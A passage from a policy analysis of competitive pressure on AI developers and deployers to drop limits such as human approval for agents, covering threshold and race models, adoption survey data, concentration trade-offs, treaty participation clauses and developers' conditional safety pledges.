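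| Has broken ranks before | OpenAI, with ChatGPT in 2022 | No | Yes, with open weights in 2023 | Yes, with open weights in 2025 | Yes, on price in 2024 |

The accident entries depend on who runs the software. If an agent built on a downloaded model wipes a customer's database, the customer will probably blame the company that deployed the agent, and a US court would have trouble holding a developer in Beijing or Hangzhou liable. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own models for paying customers, so a serious accident would directly reduce their income.

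Among US developers, Meta shows the most signs of being likely to break ranks, and it did refuse to slow down in 2026. This only weakly supports the checklist, since anyone filling it in now already knows what Meta did. Moonshot and DeepSeek show even more signs. They are outside any limit agreed only by US companies, and their prices affect how long those companies can keep to it. But neither matters to a three-month stop on the most capable agents, because both are too far behind.

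OpenAI's column would have looked different in November 2022, when it released ChatGPT. The company had few customers and little to lose, and Google rushed out its own chatbot within months. OpenAI now has a large business to protect, as Southwest did, although its investors still expect fast growth.

Suppliers rarely set an agent's limits, but they can help a firm that drops those limits. Nvidia sells chips to most developers and earns more when more agents run, whoever makes them. It also publishes its own open-weight models. Cloud companies that run other firms' models likewise earn more as agent use grows. A supplier with unsold computing power has little reason to refuse to serve a defector.

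The hardest defector to identify is a company that nobody is watching yet. Few people outside China followed DeepSeek in early 2024. A newcomer has no market share to protect or promises to keep, so the useful warning is a small sign, such as larger firms cutting their prices in response to an unknown developer's.

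## Estimating when other firms will follow

After one firm drops a limit on its AI agents, its rivals may follow within weeks, only after several other firms do, or never. Sociologists and economists have models of how such changes spread. Business surveys provide some of the data for these models, but few surveys cover agents that run unsupervised.

### One person's threshold

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people standing in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, the two bring in the third, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

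If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, leaving nobody at 1 and two people at 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter notes that a newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker in the second.

### Thresholds for dropping human approval

A firm's threshold depends on what it earns by staying, and in the market of five coding-agent firms, those earnings fall with each defection. Suppose each firm expects that if it leaves, all the others will follow and each firm will earn $10 million.

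When no firm has defected, staying is more profitable for any firm patient enough to have a discount factor of at least 0.5. After one defection, a firm that leaves earns $25 million for one month and $10 million a month afterwards, while a firm that stays earns $15 million every month. Staying is then more profitable only if the discount factor is at least 0.67. After two defections, a firm that stays earns only $10 million a month, the same as it would eventually earn by leaving, so even the most patient firm leaves. A firm's threshold, the number of defections it takes to make it leave, is therefore 0 if its discount factor is below 0.5, 1 if it is from 0.5 up to 0.67, and 2 if it is at least 0.67.

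| Discount factors of the five firms | Thresholds | Average threshold | Firms that end up dropping the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.3, four at 0.99 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| One at 0.3, one at 0.6, three at 0.99 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Five at 0.6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The firms in the last row are the most willing to leave on average, but none leaves because none will go first. In the first row, Elm leaves and four healthy firms keep following the rule despite lower profits. If one of those four were less healthy, the rule would end.

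Fear of the next departure, which drove Dogwood out in the original example, lowers these thresholds further.

### Large groups and the tipping point

Thousands of deployers may each decide whether to let their agents act without approval. Granovetter's rule for a large group is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share that has switched by time t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. He applied it to thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2 points, the switching stops at 6% or less. Just above that value, nearly everyone switches.

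With a standard deviation of 12 points, it stops at about 4% of firms. With 13, the share grows like this:

| Round | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that have dropped approval | 3% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 23% | 45% | 94% |

At most a tenth of the firms switch in the first six rounds, but nearly all have switched five rounds later. Slow early switching is therefore weak evidence that a limit on agents will hold.

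The group with a standard deviation of 12 can also tip. If something such as a large vendor changing a default setting pushes adoption from 4% to above roughly 9%, the rest will follow. That 9% is the group's tipping point, the level of adoption beyond which each further adopter brings in at least one more. A group can tip well before it falls below its provision point, the number of firms that must hold back, because the tipping point depends on how firms react to each other.

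### Tipping sets

Some firms matter more than others in starting such a change. Heal and Kunreuther's *Tipping Climate Negotiations* defines a tipping set as a group of actors who can get everyone else to switch by switching together. Tipping sets exist in games where switching becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others switch.

*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) uses airline security as an example. An airline that screens its own bags still carries unscreened ones transferred from other airlines, so screening protects it better when the others screen too. A few large airlines might therefore lead the rest to screen by doing so first. The paper also shows that the smallest group able to get the others to follow is the cheapest to win over, so a regulator with a limited budget should look for that group instead of paying every firm a little.

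In the coding-agent market, once Elm has defected, any one of the other four firms is a tipping set, because if it defects too, the remaining three lose nothing by following.

Restoring the rule is harder than dropping it. If all five firms have dropped the rule and three restore it, those three earn $10 million each, the same as they did without it. Four firms would have to restore it together to be better off, at $15 million each. The fifth would still earn more without the rule unless the others threatened to drop it again.

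### Why firms wait or rush

The people in Granovetter's model react to what others have already done, while firms also consider how others will respond to their own moves. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), in which firms choose whether to switch to a new technology that is worth more if others switch too.

In Farrell and Saloner's model, each firm knows how much it wants the new technology but not how much the others do. The keenest firms switch at once, and the least keen never do. Those in between switch only if another firm already has. If every firm is in between, nobody switches, even when they would all have gained from switching. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia.

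A limit on agents may last a long time through inertia alone. Several vendors might each be willing to stop requiring human approval, but none wants to be the only one whose agent wipes a customer's data without human sign-off. An assessor could easily mistake this reluctance for commitment until one vendor drops the requirement and the others follow at once.

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) describes the opposite problem, excess momentum. New users choose the new technology because it suits them and ignore the harm to people still using the old one. As the old technology loses support, the remaining users switch too, although users overall may have been better off before. A vendor whose customers expect overnight work as standard is in a similar position to the users who switched last.

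### How many firms use agents

Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the UK, the Office for National Statistics found that 18% of businesses with at least ten staff used large language models in June 2026.

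Surveys of executives give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of surveyed firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia had adopted AI. Part of the gap comes from company size, since most businesses are tiny and larger ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses Census data, puts AI use at 18% of US firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted figure is better for judging competitive pressure, since a vendor loses more when a large customer changes its expectations.

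Spending is also modest. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly in late 2025, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). About 59% of their firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000 in 2026 and the median small one $12,500. Most of the money was for subscriptions, services and training. A firm that mainly buys subscriptions gets whatever approval settings its vendor chooses, so a few vendors could shift thousands of firms at once by changing their defaults.

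None of these figures separates a pilot, a limited trial that someone watches, from an agent that runs unsupervised. The nearest evidence concerns how much people check:

- In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 84% of businesses that used AI had at least some human input or checking of its outputs, and 2% had none.
- In the US Census data, 66% of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks.
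- Trade & Industry Development reports that 6% of small-business workers who use AI automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

If 18% of firms use AI and 2% to 6% of those let it run with little or no checking, then about 1% of all firms, or fewer, run AI that way. This estimate is crude because it mixes data from two countries and combines answers from workers and firms. The share is probably much higher in coding, since many experienced Claude Code users had stopped approving actions by hand.

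When the share is 1%, an assessor cannot tell which of the two bell curves describes the real firms. After one round, the share rises to 2% in the group that stops at 4% and to 3% in the group that ends near 100%.

### Whether competitors' use is the reason

The best evidence on imitation comes from a randomised trial in a December 2025 survey of euro-area firms. According to the Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), around 80% of firms underestimated the share of similar firms using AI, by about 18 percentage points on average. Firms told about their competitors' past AI investment expected future adoption to be about 4 percentage points higher and slightly raised their own planned investment.

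The information was assigned at random, so it must have caused the change. Competitors' behaviour therefore matters, but the effect was small, and planned spending is very different from dropping an approval rule.

If firms underestimate how many others have abandoned a limit, the number may already be high enough that some of them would follow if they knew it. A public record of who has kept the limit could then start a rush to abandon it, if it showed that twice as many firms had done so as people thought.

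Surveys that ask for reasons give less reliable answers, because the answers partly reflect the choices that the researchers offer. Tech.co's *Study*, based on more than 1,000 managers, reports that 58% of businesses using AI started because of "pressure from competitors". But the managers were asked where the pressure to adopt AI came from, which assumes there was some. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to rate a list of motives, and production efficiency came top, but the list did not include rivals' use of AI.

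### Muse and Dots

In September 2026 two large companies launched similar agents three weeks apart. Meta released Muse, a free personal agent, to adults in the United States on September 8. Meta says Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse starts a job once the user authorises it, and a second agent, Sentinel, watches for actions the user has not approved (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*).

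OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. The user gives a dot a goal and limits on what it may do alone, and the dot works in the background, asking for help when needed. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, calls the product an answer to Meta's Muse, which had topped the app download charts. The same day, Meta connected Muse to tools that small businesses use. Hale (2026), in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*, notes that this came only weeks after Muse's consumer launch.

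The case suggests two estimates, both of which need correcting. The first is a threshold: OpenAI needed at most one large rival to move before it sold an always-on agent. The second is a reaction time of three weeks.

OpenAI can hardly have built Dots in three weeks, and it launched the product at its annual developer event, so Muse may have affected the timing or publicity more than the decision to launch. Both products also trace back to OpenClaw, an always-on agent that ran on users' own computers. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), drawing on The Verge, reports that OpenClaw inspired Muse and that OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger. OpenAI might have launched Dots without any push from Meta.

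Neither company dropped human approval, since both let users decide what the agent may do alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day earlier, and that Dots runs on the existing GPT-6 Astra. A developer can keep a limit on its models while it races to sell more autonomous products, so an assessor should estimate a separate threshold for each kind of restraint.

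### A method for estimating thresholds

Granovetter suggests reading thresholds from the order in which people act. Suppose ten vendors sell agents, each needs up to two months to react, and the assessor looks at the record in December:

| Vendor | Dropped approval in | Others that had already dropped it | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | March | 1 | 1 |
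| D | June | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The other six | Not yet | 4 | 5 or more |

D's threshold must be above 1, because D kept the rule when only A had dropped it. The six remaining firms have kept the rule for six months since the fourth departure, so each must have a threshold of at least 5. Any of them might leave after one more departure, or never. The record is more precise about the firms that have already left than about these six, whose behavior the assessor still needs to predict.

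For the rest, the assessor can work through these steps:

1. Define the act narrowly, for example "lets agents change live databases without a person's approval", and leave out pilots.
2. Look at how many rivals had moved before each remaining firm copied earlier changes, such as price cuts or always-on agents.
3. Adjust for the signs that make a firm likely to break ranks, such as spare capacity or a small market share.
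4. Give more weight to the rivals a firm watches most closely.
5. Start from today's count, add one departure, and see who follows. Then repeat with each threshold moved up or down by one.

Granovetter gives an example of the fourth step. A person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, so they would stay out if they gave everyone equal weight. But they know 20 people there, 15 of whom are rioting, and they count friends double. The weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so they join. A bank may likewise give more weight to what three other banks do than to what thirty retailers do.

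The last step shows how sensitive the forecast is to small differences in thresholds. Suppose the six remaining vendors have thresholds of 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 9, and the one with a threshold of 8 leaves early because it is short of cash. It is the fifth to leave, so both vendors with a threshold of 5 follow, then the one with a threshold of 6, and departures stop at eight. If the two lowest thresholds were 6 instead of 5, no one would follow and departures would stop at five.

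Granovetter describes a test of such methods by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the women's traits in 18 villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were much better than those from ordinary statistics when the traits explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. However, he could not have measured some of the traits before adoption, so the result overstates how well the method would forecast. An assessor with ten vendors and a few rough signs can probably explain less than half of the variation and should report a range of outcomes.

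Asking firms about their plans can help. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that US businesses' six-month forecasts of their own AI use were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. The forecasts were less accurate when the technology was new. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Unsupervised agents are about as new to most firms now as chatbots were then, so halving the planned growth is a reasonable first correction.

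### What can mislead the estimate

Firms can act in sequence without reacting to each other. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of people who put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower, each because of the rain. AI vendors could respond in the same way to a new model that makes far fewer mistakes. If each dropped its approval rule as soon as it finished its own tests, the dates would look as if the vendors had thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with each waiting for the one before it. Persuading the first vendor to restore its rule would then not stop the others.

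To tell whether firms are dropping approval because of the model or to imitate the defector, an assessor can compare the defector's direct competitors with firms that use the same model but sell to different customers. If both groups drop approval at the same time, the model is the likelier cause, but if the direct competitors drop it first, imitation is more likely.

A change in a survey's wording can look like a rush to adopt AI. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Poleg, in *Old/New*, charts the two versions as separate series so that readers don't mistake the jump for growth. An assessor who joined the two series would infer that many firms had low thresholds for adopting AI and had just crossed them.

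Adoption can also reverse. Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* describes a fall in AI use among large US firms, the first clear decline since 2023. The simplest version of Granovetter's model leaves out such reversals because it assumes that nobody who joins a riot leaves it, though he notes that departures could prompt more departures. If two vendors brought back approval after an accident, a third that had dropped it only because five rivals had done so might bring it back too. The assessor should therefore count only the firms that run agents without approval today, not every firm that has ever tried it.

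## Testing whether fewer actors would make restraint easier

If a limit on AI agents fails because one firm abandons it and others follow, reducing the number of firms seems like an obvious remedy. Governments could do this by approving mergers, licensing only a few developers, or moving the most advanced work into one national project.

### The case for concentration

With fewer developers, there is less chance that one of them misjudges a release and goes ahead. In the earlier example, where each developer has a 16% chance of misjudging, going from five developers to two halves that risk from 58% to 29%. Smaller groups also need less patience to keep cooperating, as in a price cartel. They are easier to monitor too, because nine developers that check on one another directly form 36 pairs, while three developers form only three.

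A bigger firm also bears more of the harm it causes. In the coding-agent market, Elm gained $10 million a month at the expense of its four rivals by dropping the approval rule. A company that owned several of the five products would take part of that gain from its other products.

| Products the company owns | Monthly gain from dropping the rule on one of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | $5 million |
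| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | –$5 million |
| 5 | –$10 million |

If one company bought three of the products and another bought the remaining two, the smaller company would still gain $5 million from each product it released from the rule. A smaller fine than before would deter it, but the temptation would disappear only if one company owned all five.

Even a monopolist ignores harm to people outside the industry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a monopolist releases an AI system at the right time for society only when the harm to others per dollar of its liability equals the benefit to customers per dollar of its profit. If customers gain $3 for every dollar of profit but the public suffers $9 of harm for every dollar of liability, the monopolist releases too early.

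### When extra teams raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus care wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its level of care, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

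Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If the teams know each other's abilities, the best one always wins, and its level of care is

care = Δ / e (at most 1)

where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.05 gives 90%. The number of teams does not appear in the formula. Extra teams raise the danger because they make a close second more likely. When µ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

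The formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 0.5:

| Importance of skill (µ) | What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | Only its own ability | 56% | 72% |
| 5 | Everyone's ability | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | Only its own ability | 3.0% | 1.3% |

In the last row, adding teams makes the race safer. Each team there knows only its own ability and cuts corners only if it is weak, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak. AI developers can test each other's released models, so the rows where teams know everyone's ability probably fit them better.

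### Why firms that fear disaster still race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety slows the firm down but makes disaster less likely if it gets there. In the model, when the same industry resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed in total, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

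In the model, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets they expect to lose, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In an invented example, AGI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 120, and otherwise is worth 100 to the firm that builds it. A firm with no rivals expects 50 − 60 = −10 from building it, so it holds back. If five equal firms race, each has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects 10 − 60 = −50. A firm that stays out while the others race expects −60, so it joins.

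Making the disaster ten times worse does not change that decision, because staying out would be worth −600 and joining −590. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same result for two players. Each suffers the loss either way, so it cancels out when they compare their options.

In the example, each firm would be 50 better off if nobody raced, so each has a selfish reason to want a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. The rule would still need enforcement. A firm that secretly continued alone could spend more on safety because it would have no rival to race. If that cut the chance of disaster to 30%, building AGI would be worth 70 − 36 = 34, so the firm would want to cheat.

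### Computing limits, mergers and public projects

Governments often consider limiting developers' computing power. In the Chicago model, such a limit always delays AGI, but it makes disaster less likely when AGI arrives only if the number of firms is above the critical size. Below that size, it makes disaster more likely.

With few players, firms expect to profit from AGI, so they have a reason to protect its value, and extra resources let them invest in safety as well as speed. Suppose each of two firms has 100 units of computing power and thinks it must use 60 for speed to keep up with the other. That leaves 40 for safety. A cap of 70 units per firm would leave only 10, unless both firms also used less for speed.

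Dziuda therefore favours combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. But nobody knows the critical size for real AI developers. An assessor could ask whether a firm's managers would still want to build AGI if no rival were trying to. If they would not, the market is probably above the critical size, and a computing limit is more likely to help.

Adding a competitor can also help if that competitor puts safety before speed. The model suggests that a government project of this kind could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to behave more cautiously, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this works only in some circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues' measure of enmity suggests why it might work, since a firm that would not much mind its rival winning has less reason to cut corners.

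### A merger compared with a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the difference between having fewer labs and giving them all the same rule. In the paper's model, labs race from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, and each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Unlike in the Chicago model, each lab keeps its own computing power when others join.

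| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of the race in months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 3 under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Merging three labs into two would cut the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule binding all three would cut it by 69. The labs race because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. Gan calculates that a lab would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the running total of monthly risks by at least 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

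Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less. If one of the three labs slows to 0.06%, its rivals cut their own share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. This is less encouraging than the Chicago finding that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to caution.

Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The table also assumes the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, labs might slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with each addition from one lab to five.

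### Whether two close rivals race harder than ten

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the Chicago model, found the opposite in the model of reckless firms described earlier, where the risk was highest with two competitors and fell as more joined. The results differ because of what each firm stands to lose.

Suppose equal firms compete for one prize, and a firm can cut a safety corner to improve its odds of winning by a tenth.

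| Firms | Chance of winning before | Points gained by cutting the corner | Gain relative to the firm's earlier chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.4 | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 9% |

If a disaster would make each firm lose a fixed amount, the incentive to cut corners depends on how many percentage points doing so adds to a firm's chance of winning, and it is strongest for a firm with one rival. If a firm would lose only the prize it hopes to win, the incentive depends on the relative increase in that chance, and it is strongest for firms with many rivals. Google, with a large advertising business to lose, is closer to the first case, and a startup with nothing but its AI models is closer to the second. Mergers among startups may therefore do more for safety than mergers among giants.

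Models also differ on how the gap between competitors affects restraint. In Armstrong's model, teams are most reckless when they are nearly level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two level firms can pause together, while a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Pausing together pays more than racing once the risk of disaster is high enough compared with the profits from racing. If racing made both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and safety research advanced at half the speed of a racing firm, a disaster risk of 5% a year would be enough.

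Armstrong's race ends when one team wins, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms go on earning money and can react to each other. An assessor should therefore ask whether a lead of a few months could settle the contest. If it could, close rivals are dangerous, but otherwise they may be best placed to restrain each other.

Having few actors does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that two firms can race until disaster is certain if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or doubts that it ever will. When each can see immediately that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they race, and the argument for this limit extends to more than two firms.

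Firms with similar technology may also release too early. A head start over a rival is worth most when both firms' systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise one of them has to withdraw. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is 49% if their risks are unrelated and 70% if they share every flaw. Choi and colleagues therefore find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as technologies become more alike. When firms' own tests are poor, each may instead wait for the other to release first and reveal the dangers.

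If every lab published its findings immediately, the labs would stay so close that none could get ahead. The labs in Gan's model would then have no incentive to race and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Open-weight models bring only part of this benefit because releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Experiments with more than two companies

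In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of people chose between Safe and Unsafe development, so the results don't show how larger groups would behave. In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues extended the game to as many as five companies in *Humans Are More Diverse*, with language models as the players. They compared the models with the original human data in the two-company version.

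| Player, two-company race | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but people varied far more than any model did. Some people were cautious throughout and others reckless, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

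Pham and colleagues ran the larger races with only two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily as companies were added, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

Adding companies also changes the payoffs. Safe development costs each company 1 per round, and the companies split a benefit of 4. If everyone plays Safe, each earns 0.33 a round with three companies and loses 0.2 with five. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of group size from the effect of lower payoffs. It also has no human data for groups of three or more.

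The models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

Instructions affected the models' choices much more than the number of competitors did. When Pham and colleagues had a model play a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one, its rate of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let agents make competitive decisions, an assessor may learn more from the agents' instructions than from the number of competitors.

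### An older model of unequal competitors

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated populations of 100 or more developers. Each developer's strategy was either to always follow safety precautions or to never follow them, and developers copied the strategies of others who were doing better. In a short race where ignoring safety made a developer 1.5 times as fast and carried a 33% to 78% risk of disaster, unsafe development tended to spread even though everyone would have been better off with safe development.

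Results were similar whether every developer competed with every other or each competed with only four neighbours. Unsafe development became much rarer when a few developers competed with very many others and most competed with only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues concluded that a regulator might influence a whole industry through a small minority of its members.

This is stronger evidence that unequal markets make restraint easier than that small ones do. It probably fits the thousands of firms that build or deploy agents better than the handful of frontier developers, who nearly all compete with each other. The model also leaves out the shared danger that drives the Chicago model, because a disaster hurts only those who took the risk.

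### What concentration costs

With fewer developers, fewer people decide what AI does and who may use it. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but warns that safety is becoming a reason to let a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski proposes a well-funded research commons instead.

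A single national project would concentrate power further. *Should there be just one western AGI project* notes that it would leave fewer projects to race each other, but that China might speed up in response. The paper also finds the effect on security unclear, because one project could put more resources into protecting its model weights but might also provoke larger and earlier attacks.

Concentration may not last either. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) points out that the industry is highly innovative despite having few firms, and that the prospect of monopoly profits can encourage innovation. This weakens a limit on AI agents, because high profits pay for faster development and attract newcomers, as they did when Chinese producers broke the vitamin B6 cartel. Within a year, developers four to eight months behind could replace the competitors that a merger removed.

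### Judging number and closeness together

| Developers | What to expect | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Few and close | A hard race if a short lead could be decisive, otherwise a good chance of mutual restraint | One rule that binds all of them |
| Few and far apart | The leader can hold back while its lead lasts, but the follower keeps going | A limit shorter than the lead, and secure model weights |
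| Many and close | Someone will probably leave, and the others will feel pressure to follow | Rules set by governments, perhaps with limits on computing power |
| Many and far apart | Only developers that can catch up during the limit can break it | Agreement among the few leaders, and a fresh count after each major release |

The last row needs careful reading when a limit is meant to prevent a single catastrophic accident, because a distant follower may already have an agent that could cause one. If it does, its distance from the leaders offers no protection.

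Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only three companies, and they are closely matched. A common rule would do more to support a three-month limit on their best agents than a merger between two of them. A twelve-month limit would also have to cover at least four Chinese developers, and mergers among US companies would not remove them.

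## Designing an agreement that survives a defector

Even after a merger or two, several developers could still break a limit on AI agents. The others can prepare for that when they write the agreement. They have to decide whether each pledge depends on what the rest do, how quickly members find out about a breach, and whether a law should bind firms that never signed. They must also comply with competition law.

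### Pledges that depend on other members

If Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood promise to keep the approval rule whatever happens, Elm earns $30 million a month by dropping it and $20 million by keeping it. If they promise to keep it only while Elm does, Elm's extra profit ends when they drop it too, but then one firm in trouble can end the rule for everyone.

Treaties often have a minimum-participation clause, under which they take effect only when enough countries have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals.

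Such a clause can bring more developers into an agreement. In the earlier example of twenty developers, each one that held back lost $10 million a month but provided a benefit of $4 million a month to every developer, including itself, and only three joined. Suppose the agreement binds nobody unless at least fifteen developers keep it. With fifteen members, each is $50 million a month better off than with no agreement. If a member left, the agreement would end and that member would lose the $50 million a month, so it stays.

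The threat is hard to believe, though. If one member left, the other fourteen would each be $46 million better off carrying on than giving up. Compared with having no agreement, a member that expects them to carry on would be $56 million better off if it left and $50 million better off if it stayed. The clause therefore deters departures only if the members cannot easily rewrite it. It must also apply after the agreement takes effect, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides for that.

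A demanding entry-into-force clause gives each necessary member a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature, some still have not. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after winning European support for its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

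The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. This penalized outsiders without requiring members to drop their own limits, which is the main drawback of retaliating in kind. Large customers could do something similar by refusing to buy from a firm that drops a limit on agents. That would hurt Elm much more than it would hurt a developer that gives its model away.

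### Escape clauses in developers' own policies

AI developers also make conditional pledges in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

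Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. It gave that up in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, explains that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

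| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that case | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
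| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means, roughly, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or one whose help doubles the pace of AI progress.

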